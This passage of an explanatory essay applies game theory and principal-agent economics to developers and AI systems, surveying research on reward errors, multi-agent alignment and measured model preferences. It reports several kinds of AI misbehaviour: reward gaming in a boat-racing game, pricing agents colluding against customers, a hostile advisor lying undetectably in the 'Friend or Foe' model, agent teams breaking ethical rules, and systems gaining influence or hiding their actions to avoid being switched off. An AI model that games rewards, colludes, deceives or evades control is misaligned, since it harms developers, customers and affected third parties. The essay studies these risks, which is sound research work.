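Two other assumptions exclude the running example. Principals in a delegation game never act, but the developer checks work. If the developer handed the checking to a second AI system, one principal would have two agents, which the model also rules out. Sourbut and colleagues leave both restrictions for future work. Later research has mostly taken up parts of the problem separately instead of extending the four measures.

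Having several agents can help a principal. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies one user who deals with a group of AI systems, none of which needs to share the user's preferences. In its experiments, enlarging the group to five or six systems raised the user's equilibrium payoff, and groups with a lower misalignment score served the user better. The score describes the whole group, so it can fall without any single system becoming better aligned.

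Teams of AI agents can also be less aligned than single agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 12 tasks, set in a consultancy and a software team. The teams were better at reaching business goals but worse at keeping to the ethical rules that developers had trained the models to follow. Agents working on a narrow piece of a task overlooked constraints on the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. Alignment here means following a specification, so we can't enter the results in the formulas above. But they suggest that a developer can't learn how a team will behave by testing its members one at a time.

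An agent in such a team can also be a principal. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes supervising agents that pass subtasks to other agents and combine the results without seeing everything those agents saw. Delegation games do not model agents that are also principals.

An agent may share its principal's values but hold different beliefs. Sourbut and colleagues' measures would count a harmful belief simply as low capability. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats values and beliefs separately, for one principal and one agent, and analyzes when the principal should be willing to delegate every decision. If the two share the same values and face the same problems, this requires the principal to be ready to defer completely to the agent's expectations. If their values differ, it requires nearly perfect alignment.

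In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) lets the principals choose how to describe their wishes to a proxy, such as a bidding program or a language model, which then acts for them. Dube proves that the most a principal can gain by giving a false description equals the difference between the principal's payoff from an honest description and the highest payoff that any description could have produced.

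A safety rule might limit a bidder's proxy to bidding at most 40% of the value it is told. If the bidder's best bid is half of what the item is worth to them, they can still get that bid by overstating the value by a quarter. Dube tested language models from five providers under a similar cap and found that exaggerating the value benefited the bidder with every one.

An agent that does the same thing whatever it is told gives its principal no reason to lie, but it may be useless, so honest instructions don't show that the agent is competent. Exaggerated instructions also undermine attempts to measure alignment, because an observer who inferred the principal's payoffs from them would compare the agent with preferences the principal doesn't have.

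*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites Sourbut and colleagues for the point that aligning each agent with its own principal doesn't prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. It also describes collusion between agents that ought to compete, a danger their model leaves out. If two shops' pricing agents learn to keep prices high together, both shops profit, and the agents score well on collective capability. The customers who pay the higher prices aren't principals, so neither table includes their losses.

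## What the split shows about a developer and an AI system

Delegation games take the agents' payoffs as given. In practice, developers usually write the reward that trains an AI system, intending it to represent what they want. The reward may still be wrong in places, so one could also interpret the zero-sum part as showing where the errors are.

### Conflict as an error in the reward

Suppose the system's payoffs are the developer's payoffs plus an error E, so that B = A + E. The formulas for the split become

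Z = (A − B)/2 = −E/2 and C = (A + B)/2 = A + E/2.

The zero-sum part is therefore minus half the error. If the reward has no errors, Z is zero everywhere and the two sides are playing a common-interest game. In the running example, the error B − A is:

| Developer, AI system | Careful | Quick |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | −2 | 6 |
| **Check** | 0 | −2 |

Dividing these numbers by −2 gives the earlier Z. The 6 accounts for 36 of the 44 units of squared error. It is the entry for quick work that the developer accepts, which leaves the developer 2 worse off but earns the system full approval. A developer with time to correct only one entry should probably correct this one.

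The other half of the error goes into C, so C doesn't match the developer's goal. It gives accepted quick work a payoff of 1, while the developer's own payoff is −2. An error-free system would have the developer's payoffs, which are in A.

The harm an error does also depends on more than its size. The system compares careful work with quick work, so an error changes its behaviour only if the error is different for the two. When the developer accepts, the error favours quick work by 8. The developer prefers careful work by 6, so the system prefers quick work by 2. If the reward were instead 6 too high for both kinds of accepted work and correct elsewhere, the system would always work carefully, as the developer wants, but Z would still make up a quarter of the game.

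This use of the split, like every other, depends on the choice of scale. Doubling the system's payoffs doesn't change its preferences, but it removes the error at Accept/Careful and creates an error of 2 at Check/Careful. Picking the scale with the smallest total error doesn't solve this, because the two players' payoffs are slightly negatively correlated, so the error is smallest when we shrink the system's payoffs to a constant. A developer who wrote the reward as an estimate of A, in the same units, at least has a natural scale to start from. On any scale, though, the developer prefers accepted work to be careful and the system prefers it to be quick.

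No published work seems to apply the exact split to a developer and an AI system. Sourbut and colleagues' alignment score is a function of the zero-sum share, but they don't divide the payoffs this way. *The Oversight Game* (2025) is also closely related. It models an AI system that decides whether to act or to ask a human. Each side's long-run payoff is a shared potential plus a private term that its own choices can't affect, which is the potential–harmonic split with no harmonic part. But the human's private term depends on what the system does, so the human can still lose when the system gains, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The developer's game doesn't have this structure, since 89% of its incentives are harmonic.

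Alignment researchers use zero-sum games, but often for purposes other than modeling a developer and an AI system. In the games that the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes, two versions of a language model compete to give the answer that people prefer, and the developer isn't a player. A version's payoff is the probability that its answer wins, minus one half.

### Agreement without shared information

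An assistance game is a model of pure common interest. A human and an AI system have the same payoffs, so the zero-sum part, Z, is zero throughout. The system doesn't know what the payoffs are and has to learn them from what the human does.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, develops this model. It shows that uncertainty about the goal gives the system a reason to seek supervision. The human has a reason to teach by choosing actions that reveal the goal, even if those actions aren't the quickest way to do the task. A pair that works like this can do much better than a system that only imitates the human.

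Missing information can still cause large losses, even when the system shares the developer's interests. Suppose half of a developer's jobs are for release and half are prototypes. For a release, careful work is worth 4 and quick work −2. For a prototype, quick work is worth 4, while careful work arrives too late and is worth 0. The system gets exactly the developer's payoff but can't tell the two kinds of job apart. Its best policy is to be careful every time, which gives each of them an average of 2. If the system could tell the jobs apart, each would get 4.

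The developer could close this gap by putting a one-letter label on each job. But if the system reads the labels backwards, the average falls to −1, worse than with no labels. Hadfield-Menell finds the same danger in a model where the human is still learning which of several options is best and uses actions purely as signals. The human and the AI system can learn as well as possible if they share a code, but can do arbitrarily badly if they don't.

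Travis LaCroix makes information one of three axes of misalignment in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. The objectives axis is how well the system's formal objective captures what the principal wants, the information axis is what the principal can observe and verify, and the principals axis is whose interests count. Progress on one axis doesn't guarantee progress on another. The error E belongs to the objectives axis and applies to only one principal.

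The running example shows why the information axis needs separate treatment. The developer and the system would reach Accept/Careful only if the developer could see how the system had worked, yet C and Z are the same whether or not the developer can see this.

LaCroix illustrates how the axes interact with predictive policing, in which software suggests where to send officers. The software is meant to reduce crime, but it learns from arrest records, which measure police activity better than crime. Heavily policed areas produce more arrests, so the software suggests sending more officers there. The residents are affected most and have the least power to correct the software. If we model only the developer and the system, neither payoff table includes the residents' losses, so Z could be zero while the system seriously harms them.

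LaCroix concludes that complete alignment, on every axis and for everyone affected, is an incoherent goal for sufficiently complex systems. The practical question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve it. LaCroix expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general and affect more people, but presents this as a structural claim, not a theorem. By contrast, the protein-folding program AlphaFold has a narrow task and a clear objective, and affects few people whose interests conflict.

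### A system that may be friend or foe

Worst-case models go to the other extreme and assume that the system wants whatever is worst for the developer, which makes the game zero-sum.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) puts both extremes in one model. A designer chooses which patients to treat and how much to tell an AI system that gives advice. The system either shares the designer's preferences or has exactly the opposite ones, and the designer doesn't know which. The designer gets 1 for treating a patient who needs it, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for not treating.

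In one example, the designer knows that 40% of patients need treatment and gives the system an attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In both the best and worst cases, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. In the best case, the system reports this and the designer gets 0.4. In the worst case, the system reports that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. This agrees with the known total of 40%, so the designer can't detect the lie. The designer treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and gets −0.6.

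A designer who gives the system no information treats nobody and gets 0. If these were the only two options, sharing the attribute would be worthwhile only if the designer put more than 60% of the weight on the best case. Fudenberg and Liang's compromise is to reveal attributes that pick out small groups. If 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute singles out 1% of all patients, a hostile system can cause mistaken treatment for at most that 1%. It can't claim that most of the others need treatment, because the designer knows that only 25% of all patients do.

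One payoff table can't express this kind of uncertainty. If the system is equally likely to be a friend or a foe, averaging the two sets of payoffs gives it 0 at every outcome, the same as for a system that doesn't care what happens. The common-interest share is 50% in both cases. But an indifferent system has no reason to mislead anyone, while a system that could be either friend or foe has an even chance of doing the most harm it can.

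### Can the developer design the conflict away?

One objection to all these models is that the developer chooses the system's payoffs. Unlike a car owner, who can't change a mechanic's preferences, a developer can change the system's reward and retrain it. LaCroix similarly argues that people bring their own values to a job, whereas an AI system's "values" are the objective somebody programmed, so there is no inherent conflict between the two sides. On this view, any conflict in the developer's game is a design fault.

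In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) accept that the developer sets the goal but doubt that anyone can set it perfectly. They compare rewards with contracts. An ideal contract would specify what the agent gets for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts have gaps because people can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some facts. Rewards have gaps for similar reasons. A system that OpenAI rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing game learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

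Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call faulty rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Once training begins with such a reward, the system and the human can each do well by their own standard in ways that leave the other worse off. This can happen even if the system doesn't resist shutdown or manipulate anybody.

In economics, one drastic remedy for some contract problems is to sell the project to the agent for a fixed sum. The agent then keeps all the returns, and so has every reason to make the right choices. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see the equivalent for AI as giving the system the true human payoffs, which would make E zero. Nobody can do this completely, but the idea suggests rewarding a system for wider results as well as its immediate task. For example, a program that tags photos for a social network might also lose reward when its tags bring the company bad publicity.

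Another lesson they draw from economics is that rewarding one part of a job more accurately can lead to worse work overall. If schools pay teachers according to test scores, teachers may neglect things that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. It can be better to weaken the incentive for the measurable part or leave it out.

In the developer's game, time and computation are easy to measure but care is not. Careful work earns the system 2 instead of 4 only because the reward deducts 2 for the time and computation it uses. If the developer removed this deduction, careful work would earn 4 whether or not the developer checked it. Quick work would no longer have any advantage, and even rare checks would make careful work strictly better for the system. The squared errors in the reward would still add up to 44, because the change replaces an error of −2 at Accept/Careful with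 an error of 2 at Check/Careful. The reward would therefore be no more accurate, but its errors would do less harm. The drawback is that the system would have no reason to save computation.

### How much could the errors cost?

Economists often measure the cost of delegation by agency rents, the amount an agent gets beyond the minimum it would accept for the job because the principal can't monitor it perfectly. If the AI system would get 0 without the job, its equilibrium payoff of 2 is a rent. The developer's loss of 3 compared with Accept/Careful is separate from this rent, and none of it goes to the system.

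The economist Robin Hanson used agency rents to criticise a scenario by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems become very good at pursuing what people can measure instead of what people want, and some systems come to seek influence for its own sake. People gradually lose control of the future. Hanson took this to mean that smarter agents would extract rents so large that people would end up far worse off. He argued that research on principals and agents is strong evidence against rents that high.

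Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* and asked Christiano for a reply. Christiano said the scenario doesn't need unusually high rents. Ordinary rents would make AI systems richer as a group, and people would also get richer but lose influence relative to them. People would be worse off in absolute terms only if a conflict followed. Christiano compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off unless it leads to conflict.

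Whether this situation counts as common interest depends on what the payoffs measure. Suppose a developer with 100 units of wealth and a system with 10 do a job that pays them 4 and 2. Both get richer, but the developer's share of their combined wealth falls from 90.9% to 89.7%. If they care about wealth, the job is good for both. If they care about their share of influence, and influence follows wealth, one side's gain is always the other's loss.

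Carlier and Davidson conclude that Hanson's evidence doesn't contradict Christiano's scenario. Principal–agent models can help estimate the rents agents extract from a job, but not what agents do with them afterwards. Carlier and Davidson still think the size of the rents matters, because it affects how much influence AI systems will have. Rents should rise as tasks become more complex and harder to monitor, and fall if many AI systems compete for the same work.

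They also consider an older scenario, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a very capable system pursues a badly specified goal by disastrous means that nobody foresaw. The harm comes from the job itself, so delegating it would be extremely harmful. But most principal–agent models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out this scenario. Economists could easily add an unforeseen action to a model, but that wouldn't show whether one exists. The developer's game has the same limitation. Its common-interest share of 58% covers only the two actions in the table, so it wouldn't change if the system had a third that the developer had never thought of.

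Two further assumptions make this research hard to apply to advanced AI. The first is that the principal reasons at least as well as the agent. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well. The second, found in most models, is that somebody can enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson reply that people would soon stop using AI systems they couldn't hold to an agreement. This is reasonable for ordinary software, but less so for a system that can hide what it is doing or has become too useful to switch off.

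### Does a trained model have stable payoffs?

So far, B has stood for the reward used in training. But a reward shapes a model's behaviour without necessarily becoming the model's goal, so B might describe the finished system poorly. Several research groups have tried to measure language models' preferences directly.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They swapped the order of each pair to cancel out any bias towards the first option, then fitted a set of utilities to each model's choices. The fit was better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle.

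The payoffs in a game also have to describe preferences between gambles. Larger models did better here too, because their utility for a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Presumably no developer wanted this, which is a problem for LaCroix's view that an AI system's values are just the objective somebody programmed.

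Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting utilities to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that the harder test is whether the preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one.

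Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences passed this test, and the best configuration reached 80.1%. But when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. Reasoning before answering helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, but larger models weren't consistently more coherent. With reasoning on, the "mini" version passed 74.3% of the time and the full-sized model 58.6%.

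The test is strict because a single small dip counts as a failure. A curve that moved in only one direction explained 93% of the variation on average, so the models' preferences were roughly in order. The test is lenient in one respect, because a model that never changes its answer passes. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, also had unusually flat average curves. The results are compatible with models having roughly ordered preferences, but the split adds and subtracts payoffs, so it also requires the sizes of the differences between them.

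Those sizes are also unreliable when a model estimates somebody else's preferences, as it would have to in an assistance game. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to quantify a person's preferences between flights, apartments and hotels. For example, someone who would pay $300 for one hotel room and $200 for another should be indifferent between keeping the better room and swapping it for the worse one plus $100. The models' answers broke rules like this by large margins, and no single utility function could reproduce those answers.

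Even consistent preferences may not motivate a model to do anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the earlier kind of experiment with seven models, and the utilities they fitted correctly predicted 94.4% of the models' new choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know about the promises compared work done for an outcome the model ranked high with work done for one it ranked low. They preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

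The models could have done better work, since the result beat their normal work 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to try hard. The promised outcome did sometimes matter, because work done for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models, and preferences may have more influence in other settings. But a developer who filled in B from a model's stated choices couldn't rely on those numbers to predict how carefully the model would work.

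In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) come closest to estimating B from play. They gave three models 15 preference tests, ten established and five new, and three games about contributing to a common fund, preventing a shared loss and managing a shared resource. From the models' choices, they estimated how much weight each model gave to its own money, its partner's money, inequality and the environment. They also allowed for short-sighted planning, habit and random mistakes, so that a poor move wouldn't automatically count as selfish.

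The models valued their partner's money about as much as their own in the tests, but gave it almost no weight in the games. A developer who relied on the tests would expect a system that tries to maximise the total payoff, but would get one that mostly pursues its own payoff. The partner in the games was a script whose rule the models knew, so they may have been less generous than they would be to a person. Still, the difference was not random, because the weights estimated in one game helped to predict choices in the others.

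Abels and colleagues also told the models what to value, using 24 descriptions with different priorities. In the games, the estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.87 to 0.92, which supports the view that developers can design a system's payoffs, at least in broad outline. But the results varied with the task. When the models were told to care only about the environment, the average estimated weight on it was 0.985 in the game about preventing a loss and 0.423 in the game about managing a resource. A developer who measured B on one kind of job would have to measure it again for another kind.
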